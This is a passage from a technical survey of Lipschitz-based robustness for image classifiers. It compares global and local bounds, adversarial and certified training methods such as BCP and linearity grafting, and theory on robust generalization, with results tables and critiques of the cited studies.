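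| Training | Global bound | Local bound | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,520,000,000 | 481,000,000 | 87.7% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 80.7% | 70.8% | 0% |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 80.0% | 72.3% | 0% |

Adversarial training lowered the global bound by a factor of about 67,000, although its objective doesn't contain the bound. That is a factor of about four per layer if spread evenly over eight layers.

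The adversarially trained network's local bound, $L = 18{,}500$, is still far too large to certify its predictions at this radius. The margin would have to exceed $\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$, which is about 3,700. A margin of 10, about that of Brau and colleagues' ordinary network, would certify a radius of about 0.0004.

A certified accuracy of 0 per cent means the calculation could not prove the network robust on any test image. The network might have steep regions near the images that the attack failed to find, or it might be stable around 70 per cent of them, with a bound hundreds of times too high. Together, the attack and the certificate only place the true robust accuracy between 0 and 70.8 per cent.

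The local bound is only 19 per cent below the global one for adversarial training and 27 per cent below it for TRADES, and it also certifies nothing. The result therefore does not show that the global bound fails because it covers the whole space. If these networks are as stable as the attacks suggest, most of the slack comes from multiplying norms layer by layer.

Huang and colleagues also tried a more powerful method of proof, alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier at the time. It did no better on its own, verifying 0 per cent of the images for an adversarially trained network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They then trained the same architecture with an extra penalty that encourages each ReLU unit to stay on or stay off throughout the ball. The verifier now proved 51.1 per cent of the test images robust, out of the 52.4 per cent that survived the attack. So with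 adversarial training, nearly all the images that survive an attack can be proved robust, provided that training also makes the network easy to analyse. However, clean accuracy was only 57.4 per cent, and verification took about 150 GPU hours.

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) proves that large layer norms do not imply a large Lipschitz constant, as in the example of the dead ReLU unit. It also proves that a network can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant and still be perfectly robust on separated classes.

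Liang and Huang then trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, TRADES and a third attack-based method. The robust networks' layers had norms about as large as those of ordinary networks, and clearly larger in two architectures. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found a fourfold reduction per layer in their network. Liang and Huang used the maximum norm instead of the spectral norm, and residual networks like theirs normally contain batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output and can offset large weights. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither study tests this.

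Liang and Huang penalized the norms directly in ordinary training, with mixed results. Under a very weak attack of radius 1/255 in the maximum norm, a ResNet-18 without a penalty kept 37.0 per cent accuracy. Limiting each layer's singular values to 1.5 raised this to 43.2 per cent, while the strongest penalty on the norms lowered it to 20.0 per cent. At 4/255, accuracy was practically zero with every penalty. These penalties contain no margin term, and in a plain ReLU network one can shrink every layer to norm 1 without changing any prediction. The experiment is therefore evidence against pursuing small norms for their own sake. It doesn't test certified training, which requires a large margin relative to the bound.

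### From training images to test images

The networks of Yang and colleagues had enough capacity to be stable around the training images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they classified 99.8 per cent of clean training images correctly, and 93.5 per cent under attack. Accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points lower on test images. On Restricted ImageNet the gap was 8 points, perhaps because the attack radius there is much smaller relative to the distance between classes.

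The group tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. The table shows the results on test images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy, without → with dropout | Under attack | Gap under attack, in points | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 25.7 → 6.5 | 16.5 → 11.7 |
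| SVHN | TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 91.8% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 63.2% | 23.9 → 6.0 | 5.2 → 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 49.9 → 44.1 | 26.2 → 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 42.7 → 26.5 | 13.1 → 8.1 |

Dropout helped in every respect on SVHN, and also on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy but made the network steeper and slightly less robust, and the pattern was the same with robust self-training. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's summary that dropout lowers the local slope for all methods.

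A smaller gap can also mean a worse fit to the training data. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap narrowed by 16 points. About 12 of those points came from lower accuracy under attack on the training images, and fewer than 4 came from higher accuracy on the test images. Yang and colleagues argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and that better generalization could remove it. Their dropout results partly support this, but most of the gap on CIFAR-10 remained.

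### How large a network must be to be robust on unseen inputs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, offer a less optimistic explanation, that practical networks may be too small. They compare how many parameters a network needs to be robust on a training set with how many it needs on the whole distribution. For $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions, about $Nd$ parameters are enough if the radius is less than a quarter of the separation, in line with the work on robust memorization.

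For the whole distribution, suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. The distance-based classifier is then perfectly robust, with a global constant of $1/\epsilon$, and the group show that a ReLU network can imitate it well enough to be stable at radius $c\epsilon$, for any $c<1$, with about

$$\big((1-c)\,\epsilon\big)^{-d}$$

parameters. This grows exponentially with the dimension. For some separated classes, exponential size is unavoidable even without any requirement of robustness. That result says little about images, since ordinary networks of moderate size classify images accurately. The group therefore looked for data that are easy to classify and still hard to classify robustly.

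The main theorem uses linearly separable classes. Dividing each of the first $d-1$ coordinates into $K\approx1/(2\epsilon)$ steps gives a grid of $K^{d-1}$ positions, with one data point at each. The labels can be assigned arbitrarily, and a point's last coordinate is slightly above $1/2$ if its label is positive and slightly below $1/2$ if it is negative. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right, and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a moderate number of examples.

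But an attacker can move any point across the plane with a tiny change to its last coordinate. A robust classifier must therefore correctly label the point on the plane at each grid position, using the position alone. Because the labels are arbitrary, it has to memorize $K^{d-1}$ of them.

To turn this into a size, suppose that networks with $M$ parameters were enough for every possible labelling. Li and colleagues embed all of these networks in a single larger one with about $M^3$ parameters. This network can label the grid positions in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least $K^{d-1}$. Since that dimension is at most about the square of the number of parameters, $M^6$ must be at least about $K^{d-1}$ and

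$$M\gtrsim K^{(d-1)/6}.$$

A counting argument extends the bound to classifiers that err on a small constant fraction of inputs, so a network that is exponentially too small has a robust error above a fixed level, however small the attack radius is as a fraction of $\epsilon$.

This bound applies to both local and global smoothness because the proof only requires stable predictions at the data points, which any locally or globally certified classifier has. Exponential size is therefore no reason to prefer one constraint over the other.

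The construction also shows that robust generalization on such data requires exponentially many examples as well as exponentially many parameters. At a grid position that is absent from the training set, a stable classifier gives the same prediction whether the test point lies just above or just below the plane, so it can be right for only one of the two possible labels. If the labels are random, no learning method can robustly classify more than half of the unseen positions on average, however large its network. With CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 in the maximum norm and 3,072 dimensions, the grid has $4^{3071}$ positions, so practically all of them would be unseen.

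Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size explains the observed drop in robust test accuracy, but their theorem proves only that difficult distributions exist, not that images resemble this grid. Madry and colleagues trained robust MNIST networks with only a few million parameters, which suggests that at least some image data are far easier to classify robustly.

The number of directions in which the data really vary may account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues consider data on a surface with $k$ dimensions inside the $d$-dimensional space. The sufficient number of parameters is then exponential in about $k$ instead of $d$, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Their guarantee covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, however, and an attacker who changes individual pixels has no reason to stay there. They also prove a lower bound for some classes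 on the surface:

$$\left(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

For MNIST, the cited evidence suggests that about 10 dimensions describe the digits. With 784 pixels and a separation of 0.737, the lower bound is less than one parameter. The number of parameters that suffices at an attack radius of 0.1 is above $10^{20}$, even without the logarithmic factor. These formulas leave out constants, but the range is too wide to determine how large a robust MNIST network has to be.

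Even a large enough network may learn the wrong features. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that ordinary training fits simple features first and neglects complicated robust ones. It proves that a network minimizing the training loss may have low robust accuracy if the perturbed data are harder to fit than the original data. The grid is an extreme case because its last coordinate is a simple feature and the position is a complicated one.

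### When a slope measured on a sample carries over

The slope at the training points is useful for new inputs only if it is typical of the distribution. In *Functions with average smoothness* (2020), Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich study a measure between the local and the global constant. For each input $x$, take the steepest slope from $x$ to any other input,

$$\Lambda(x)=\sup_{x'\neq x}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

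and average it over the distribution. The largest value of $\Lambda(x)$ is the global Lipschitz constant, but the average can be far lower. For $\tanh(100x)$ with data at $-1$ and $+1$, the global constant is 100 and the average is about 1.9.

This slope gives a certificate at each input, because the score at $x$ can change by at most $\Lambda(x)$ times the distance moved. In the example, the certified radius is about 0.52 at both points, compared with 0.01 from the global constant. If the average slope is $\bar\Lambda$, at most a share $\mu\bar\Lambda$ of the inputs can have a slope above $1/\mu$. If every score also has size at least 1, the remaining inputs are stable at any radius below $\mu$.

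One of the proofs shows that, with high probability, the average over the distribution is at most a constant multiple of the average over a sample, up to a small error. The guarantee is for a function determined by its values at the sample points, so it doesn't cover a trained network that may behave arbitrarily between them. It also needs a lot of data, because the bound on the failure probability becomes small only when the sample size exceeds about $(8/t)^{d+1}$, where $t$ is an accuracy parameter. In 10 dimensions, even $t=1$ would require more than 8 billion examples.

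Noise in the labels is another reason why a network can be robust on its training set and not on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study this for squared error, in order to connect the law of robustness with robust generalization. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise and $\hat R$ the clean training error of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$. An attack of size $\mu$ moves each output by at most $L\mu$, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\mu)^2$. On new data, no function can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$, so the gap is at least

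$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\mu\right)^2.$$

For example, with $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$, $L=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. The function is smooth everywhere but still has a large robust generalization gap because it fits noise. Smoothness far from the training points does not remove this part of the gap. Noise can explain the gap only to the extent that the labels are noisy.

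More and colleagues combine this with an upper limit on the gap for smooth functions to show that fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of order at least $n^{1/d}$, the order that Yihan Wu, Huang and Zhang had found for general data. For functions with a small robust loss, their lower bound also depends on the attack radius, which they present as a change in the law at the local scale. But setting the radius to zero in their inequality gives a stronger bound for the same functions. The dependence therefore comes from the method of proof, and a larger radius does not reduce the slope needed to fit the noise.

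### What wider networks do with their capacity

If robustness takes many parameters, larger networks should be more robust. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 34-layer residual networks of different widths. Robust accuracy counts an input only if the prediction is correct and the attack cannot change it. They separated these two conditions and defined perturbation stability as the share of inputs whose prediction the attack cannot change, whether or not that prediction is correct.

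The table gives their results for TRADES under PGD attacks of size 8/255 in the maximum norm. The usual penalty weight is 6, and the weights 9 and 18 gave the highest robust accuracy for each width.

| Width factor | Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
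| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the usual penalty weight, the wider network is slightly less stable, so its higher robust accuracy comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. When each network uses its best weight, the two are almost equally stable, and the wider network's clean accuracy is more than 8 points higher. Smoothness near the data therefore does require capacity, and narrow networks lose more clean accuracy to achieve it.

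Wu and colleagues attribute the lower stability to steeper local slopes. They prove that for wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, the gradient of the loss near an input is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the depth. This upper bound does not imply that gradients grow with width, but the largest gradients they found during training on CIFAR-10 did.

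A larger network can have a lower estimated slope than a smaller one trained the same way. Yang and colleagues found this with two convolutional networks on MNIST, for all ten combinations of methods and settings they used. With TRADES at $\beta=6$, moving from the smaller network to the larger one lowered the estimated slope from 2.9 to 1.4, and raised clean accuracy from 97.5 to 99.6 per cent and accuracy under attack from 93.7 to 98.7 per cent. The smaller network reached only 97.5 per cent clean accuracy on the training images, so it was probably too small for such a strong penalty.

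Extra data may help a wide network more than extra width. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the penalty weight to the width automatically and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Under attack, a 34-layer network of width factor 10 kept 54.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 28-layer network of the same width, also trained on extra unlabelled images, kept 60.0 per cent, and doubling its width raised this to 61.8 per cent.

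## Certified training with a Lipschitz bound for each example

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks near the data, but their Lipschitz bounds are too large to certify anything. To get certificates as well, engineers can include a Lipschitz bound in the training loss and compute it separately for each example, over the ball that the certificate has to cover. In ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, this raises clean accuracy by five or six percentage points and certified accuracy by two or three, compared with a global bound on the same network. This improvement would be expected if global bounds waste capacity on regions without data, but that is a poor explanation because the best-documented of these networks also has a small global bound.

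### Before local bounds entered training

Hein and Andriushchenko computed their local certificates for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. If a hidden unit has weight vector $u$, its input changes by at most $R\|u\|$ within a ball of radius $R$, which determines the smallest and largest slope the unit can have there. The squared gradient norm of the difference between two class scores is a sum over pairs of hidden units. Hein and Andriushchenko bound this sum by using the largest slopes for pairs that add to it and the smallest slopes for pairs that reduce it. Their bound accounts for units that offset each other, which a product of layer norms does not. Deeper networks would require following almost every path from input to output separately, and the amount of computation grows rapidly.

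They used this bound over the ball only after training, to compute the certificate. Their training penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularization, is the average squared difference between the gradients of the class scores at the training points, so it smooths the network at those points.

In *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020), Lee, Lee and Park still considered that local Lipschitz constants took too much computation to use in training networks with more than two layers. They proposed a compromise called box constraint propagation (BCP), which keeps the global layer norms and adds easily computed information about each input.

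BCP follows the ball of possible inputs through the network and, at each layer, keeps two sets that contain every value the hidden units can take. One is a ball with radius

$$\rho_k=\epsilon\,\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_k\|$$

after $k$ layers. The other is a box, which gives each unit an interval. To find the interval for the input of unit $i$ in the next layer, with weights $w_i$, BCP computes one interval from the ball, with half-width $\|w_i\|\rho_k$, and one from the box, with half-width $\sum_j|w_{ij}|r_j$, where $r_j$ is half the width of unit $j$'s interval. It then keeps the overlap of the two.

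At the last hidden layer, the possible values lie in both the ball and the box. The lead of the correct class over a rival class is a linear function of these values, so BCP searches their overlap for the point where the lead is smallest. It starts at the worst point of the ball, moves any coordinate outside the box to the box's edge, and stretches the remaining coordinates until the point is back on the ball's surface. Repeating this finds the exact minimum in fewer steps than there are hidden units.

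For example, suppose the lead is the sum of two hidden values and the ball has radius 1. With the ball alone, the lead can fall by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If the box limits the first value to a change of 0.1, the second can still change by $\sqrt{1-0.01}$, so the lead can fall by only about 1.09.

Training uses these smallest leads in place of the actual ones. Lee and colleagues found that the boxes reduced the resulting shift in the scores by 25 to 55 per cent on average. BCP was more than 12 times faster than CAP, the leading method based on convex relaxation, with similar certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, BCP certified 20.1 per cent of test images. Lee and colleagues believed this was the first non-trivial deterministic result on that dataset for the Euclidean norm.

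BCP is therefore already partly local. The layer norms are the same for every input, but the box depends on the input.

### Removing units that cannot change

Huang and colleagues made the layer norms depend on the input too. Their method starts with BCP's intervals for every unit. If the upper end of a ReLU unit's interval is zero or less, its output stays at zero throughout the ball, so its incoming and outgoing weights don't affect the network's slope there.

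The method therefore deletes the unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Let $P_i(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in layer $i$ that may vary around $x$ and a 0 for each constant unit. The local bound for a network with $D$ layers is

$$L(x)\le\|W_DP_{D-1}(x)\|\,\|P_{D-1}(x)W_{D-1}P_{D-2}(x)\|\cdots\|P_1(x)W_1\|.$$

Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so this bound is never larger than the global product.

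The method treats units that stay on throughout the ball the same way as units that may switch on or off. Units that stay on are linear, so one could multiply the matrices on either side of them and take the norm of the result, which would account for any cancellation between layers. But the units that may switch would then need separate terms. A three-layer network would have four terms, and their sum can exceed the global product. Huang and colleagues gave up this possible improvement to keep a bound that is always at least as good as the global one.

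With an ordinary ReLU, a unit can be constant only by being off. To create more constant units, they gave each one a ceiling $\theta$ that it learns during training:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\theta(z)=\min\{\max(z,0),\theta\}.$$

A unit whose whole interval lies above $\theta$ is also constant, so the method can delete it. This clipped ReLU is flat, then rises, then is flat again, much like the classifier Hein and Andriushchenko considered ideal. For MaxMin, the method similarly puts a learned upper limit on the larger value of each pair and a learned lower limit on the smaller one.

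### A three-layer example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with

$$W_1=W_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

a ceiling of 1 for every hidden unit, the input $x=(1,-1,0)$ and a radius of 0.1. The norms of the matrices are 3, 3 and $\sqrt3$, so the global bound is $9\sqrt3$, or about 15.6.

Within the ball, the inputs to the first three units lie in $[2.7,3.3]$, $[-2.2,-1.8]$ and $[-0.1,0.1]$. The first unit is always above its ceiling and outputs 1, the second is always off, and only the third can vary, between 0 and 0.1. The second matrix turns these values into 3, 0 and the interval $[0,0.1]$, so again only the third unit can vary. Deleting the other two units in both layers leaves each matrix with a single entry, 1. The local bound is $1\times1\times1=1$, which is also the true local constant.

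Most of the reduction in the local bound comes from the ceiling. With ordinary ReLU units, the first unit would be on and its output would vary, so only the second could be dropped. The local bound would then be $9\sqrt2$, or about 12.7.

In this example, each coordinate passes through the network separately. The steepest slopes are 9, 4 and 1, and all three can occur at the same input, so the true global constant is $\sqrt{9^2+4^2+1^2}$, or about 9.9. Most of the gap between 15.6 and 1 therefore comes from the network being less steep inside the ball than elsewhere, and the rest comes from looseness in the product.

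### From the bound to the loss

With a local bound for each training image, the simplest worst-case scores leave the correct class's score alone and raise every rival's:

$$z_j^*=z_j+\sqrt2\,\epsilon\,L(x)\qquad\text{for }j\neq y.$$

If the correct class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius $\epsilon$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss on these scores. Huang and colleagues also combined the local bound with two existing losses. One uses BCP's worst-case scores. The other comes from GloRo, a globally constrained method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that adds an extra class for inputs it can't certify.

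With the BCP loss, training starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts all the weight to the worst-case loss. Meanwhile, the training radius grows from zero to slightly more than the radius the network has to certify at test time. On CIFAR-10, these radii are 0.155 and 0.141.

An optional sparsity loss encourages units to become constant. If a unit's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, the loss adds

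$$\max(0,b)+\lambda_\theta\max(0,\theta-a).$$

The first term favours units that stay off, and the second favours those that stay above their ceiling. For a unit that can vary, the two terms sum to $\theta+(b-a)$ when $\lambda_\theta=1$, so the loss only rewards a narrower interval. The group used $\lambda_\theta=0.1$, which also pushes units towards staying off. They used this loss only on Tiny ImageNet, where the best weight raised certified accuracy from 19.9 to 20.7 per cent. A weight ten times larger gave 19.8 per cent.

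The remaining step is to compute the spectral norms. Power iteration multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales it and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the measured stretch approaches the spectral norm from below. With a global bound, each layer has one matrix that changes slowly during training, so one or a few iterations per training step are enough if each step starts from the previous step's vector. Local bounds give every image its own reduced matrices, so Huang and colleagues stored a separate vector for each image and layer.

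They also tried starting from random vectors, which saves the storage. The table gives the results for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 architecture that they also used for adversarial training.

| Starting vector | Iterations per step | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 66.8% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 65.8% | 51.6% |
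| Stored | 2 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

After only two iterations from a random start, the estimated norms are too low. Training can then reduce the loss by finding weights whose norms are underestimated, and an accurate calculation at test time certifies almost nothing. Yet this network is more accurate than the certified one on both clean and attacked images. As training enforces the bound more accurately, certified accuracy rises, but accuracy on clean and attacked images falls. Some of that accuracy is therefore lost to making the bound provable, since the attacks gave no evidence that the certified network is more robust.

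### Accuracy and cost

The next table compares ReLU networks trained with and without local bounds. The CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture as above. The radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| MNIST | Local bound, GloRo loss | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
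| MNIST | BCP | 92.4% | 65.8% | 47.9% |
| MNIST | Local bound, BCP loss | 93.0% | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local bound, GloRo loss | 76.4% | 69.2% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local bound, BCP loss | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BCP | 28.7% | 26.6% | 20.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Local bound, BCP loss | 30.8% | 28.4% | 20.7% |

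Local bounds improved all three accuracies in every pair. The table gives the best of three runs for the local method. On CIFAR-10 with the BCP loss, the three runs averaged 53.96 per cent certified accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.60, which is about 2.7 points above BCP. On Tiny ImageNet the average was 20.5 per cent, half a point above BCP, and without the sparsity loss the network scored slightly below BCP. With the GloRo loss on that dataset, the local method raised clean accuracy from 31.3 to 37.4 per cent but left certified accuracy at 13.2 per cent, and it also used a network with more layers.

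The networks being compared differ in more than the bound. The local networks also have the clipped activation, and those with the GloRo loss use BCP's boxes, which GloRo itself doesn't use. Since the experiments don't test these changes one at a time, the local norms may account for only part of the improvement.

Clean accuracy remains below the 80.7 per cent that the same architecture reached with adversarial training, by 15 points with BCP and by 10 points with the local bound.

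Training takes longer with local bounds. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images (an epoch) took 69.8 seconds, compared with 26.0 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo. CAP was much slower, at 1,369 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, where BCP is already slow, the local bound added only 16 per cent to BCP's training time.

Certification also takes more computation with the local method. As Brau and colleagues explain, a network built from layers with known Lipschitz bounds needs only a single forward pass to certify an input. The local method must repeat power iteration for each image and layer, which took 137 iterations on average to converge for one layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Huang and colleagues save time by skipping images that the global bound certifies and images on which an attack succeeds. This leaves 13.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images to check with the local bound, and certifying the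 entire test set takes about seven minutes.

### Testing the capacity explanation

Huang and colleagues designed the method because they thought that global bounds reduce a network's capacity, but the bounds they measured on CIFAR-10 don't follow the pattern this implies. If global bounds do reduce capacity, the locally trained network should become steep away from the data, where its training allows it. Its final global bound should then be higher than the BCP network's and far above its own local bounds.

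| Training | Global bound | Local bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 2% |
| Local bound, BCP loss | 7.89 | 6.68 | 15% |

The locally trained network has the lower global bound, but this comparison alone means little because the bounds depend on the scale of the scores. The network still certifies 51.0 per cent of the test images when only its global bound is used at test time, almost as many as the 51.3 per cent that BCP certifies on its own network with the help of boxes. The locally trained network also has five points more clean accuracy than BCP's.

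A global limit therefore doesn't rule out a network with these accuracies, since this one would have satisfied it. BCP's training didn't find a network as good. However, an ordinary ReLU network needs two units to imitate each clipped unit, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta)$, so a BCP network of the same size may not be able to represent the same function. That would be a limit of the architecture rather than an effect of requiring smoothness far from the data.

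The local bound is still useful at test time. The global bound certifies 51.0 per cent of the test images, and the local bound certifies another 3.3 per cent. Attacks fail on 64.8 per cent of the images, so 10.5 per cent are neither successfully attacked nor certified.

The local bound helps little unless the network is trained with it. Applying it to an already trained BCP network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3 to 51.8 per cent. The network had few units whose removal would lower the bound, because its training did nothing to encourage them.

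According to Huang and colleagues, their network had extra freedom early in training, when its global bound was higher than BCP's. They suggest that this "potentially provides larger model capacity" and makes early training easier. If so, the local bound helps the optimizer reach a better network, and capacity here means the accuracy that training reaches. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't include a BCP network with an equally loose limit at the start. If such a network reached the same accuracy, changing the training schedule would work as well as using a local bound.

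Local training may instead improve accuracy by making the network more flexible near the data. More hidden units can vary within the ball in the locally trained network than in the BCP network, even though the local bound is lower. Huang and colleagues infer that training removes the rows and columns that contribute most to the norms and leaves the others free to vary. Better use of the units near the data would improve accuracy whether or not the global bound had restricted the network elsewhere.

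One can also compare the effect of the local bound with that of the activation, because these CIFAR-10 networks all come from the same study and use the same radius.

| Activation | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | GloRo (global) | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| Clipped ReLU | Local bound, GloRo loss | 76.4% | 51.3% |
| MaxMin | GloRo (global) | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| MaxMin | Global, orthogonal layers | 75.3% | 59.2% |
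| Clipped MaxMin | Local bound, BCP loss | 77.4% | 60.7% |

Replacing ReLU with MaxMin, which preserves the length of gradients, adds 9.1 points of certified accuracy to GloRo, while the local bound adds 2.0. MaxMin adds 6.3 points of clean accuracy and the local bound adds 5.7. The local bound therefore recovers substantial clean accuracy in ReLU networks, as Huang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

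With MaxMin, most of that advantage disappears. The locally trained MaxMin network has only 0.4 points more clean accuracy than GloRo with MaxMin, and 2.1 points more than the network with orthogonal layers. The bound on these two networks also covers the whole space, so that coverage was probably not the main reason the ReLU networks lost accuracy. Local information still helps a little, since the certified accuracy of the two globally bounded MaxMin networks is 1.5 to 2.3 points lower than with the local bound.

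### Making units linear

Later work also shapes networks to make their behaviour near the data easy to bound. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replace some of a network's ReLU units with linear functions. They measure perturbations and Lipschitz constants in the maximum norm, so their constants aren't comparable with the Euclidean ones above.

A ReLU unit is unstable if it may be either on or off within the ball. To bound the output of such a unit, a verifier typically encloses its bent graph between two straight lines. The gap between the lines introduces error, which builds up from layer to layer. Replacing the unit with a linear one avoids this error, because a linear unit needs no enclosure. Tianlong Chen and colleagues introduced this replacement, called linearity grafting, in 2022. To make verification faster, they replaced units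 that were often unstable but had little influence on the network.

Han and Kim instead look for units with a large influence on the local Lipschitz constant. Starting from an adversarially trained network, they score each unit by multiplying the width of its interval by the size of its weights to selected units in the next layer. They replace high-scoring units with lines with learnable slopes and offsets, then continue adversarial training. A penalty also encourages the remaining units to stay on or stay off.

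The local Lipschitz constant guides the choice of units but doesn't appear in the training loss. The certificates come from alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier Huang and colleagues used for comparison. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255. The grafted networks also use the extra penalty and have some of their smallest weights removed.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Verified accuracy |
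|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | Adversarial | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN-B | Grafted | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| ConvBig | Adversarial | 86.8% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| ConvBig | Grafted | 69.4% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| ConvHuge | Adversarial | 89.6% | 74.1% | 0.2% |
| ConvHuge | Grafted | 68.9% | 55.8% | 51.4% |

Grafting makes it possible to prove robustness for about half of the images in each network. It also lowers accuracy under attack, by 18 points in the two larger networks. These networks have probably become less robust and much easier to analyse. ConvHuge, with 17 million parameters, loses the advantage of its size, going from the highest clean accuracy of the three networks to the lowest when grafted. Although grafting addresses only the neighbourhood of the data, here it lowers clean accuracy by more than the local bound of Huang and colleagues raised it.

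In CNN-B, the estimated local constant fell from 65.95 to 16.63. A network trained with interval bounds had a constant of 20.82, with 61.5 per cent clean and 49.5 per cent verified accuracy, so grafting was better on all three measures. But two newer certified training methods reached 57.0 and 58.3 per cent verified accuracy, with about the same clean accuracy as the grafted network. Training with them took about three hours, compared with 39 minutes for grafting without the extra penalty.

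The choice of units seems to matter little. When Han and Kim grafted the units with the lowest scores instead of the highest, the local constant rose from 16.63 to 17.49 and verified accuracy fell from 52.0 to 51.7 per cent, a difference of three images among the first 1,000 test images, the only ones they verified. On MNIST, their version verified 81.8 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for the original kind of grafting.

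One of their lemmas also needs a qualification. It states that replacing unstable units with lines of slope at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. A counterexample is the earlier function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, whose slope never exceeds 1. In a ball of radius 2 around zero, both units are unstable, and replacing both with lines of slope 1 gives $2x$. For slopes between 0 and 1, the lemma does hold if the true constant is replaced with a bound that considers every combination of units being on or off. Grafting can therefore tighten a bound while making the function steeper.

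### Local bounds for finished networks

Most methods for computing local Lipschitz bounds analyse networks after training, when the weights are fixed, so they can use much more computation than a training step allows. Huan Zhang and colleagues' RecurJac (2019) works backwards or forwards through the layers to bound the entries of the network's Jacobian, and Fast-Lip is a weaker version of the same idea. Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis (2020) computed exact local constants with mixed-integer programming, which is feasible only for small networks. CLEVER samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to estimate the largest one, but it can't certify anything because the estimate isn't a guaranteed bound.

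In 2022, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues presented a faster method for the maximum norm. It propagates bounds through the matrix of slopes and splits difficult cases into smaller ones. According to Han and Kim, its bounds are nearly as tight as those from mixed-integer programming, and it works for larger networks. They too describe it as a tool for analysis, separate from the methods that use Lipschitz constants in training.

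*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes local Lipschitz bounds in the Euclidean norm for already trained networks. It builds on LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by considering all layers together. LipSDP describes each activation by a lower and an upper limit on its slope, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. It requires a great deal of computation for deep networks because its single matrix condition grows with every layer.

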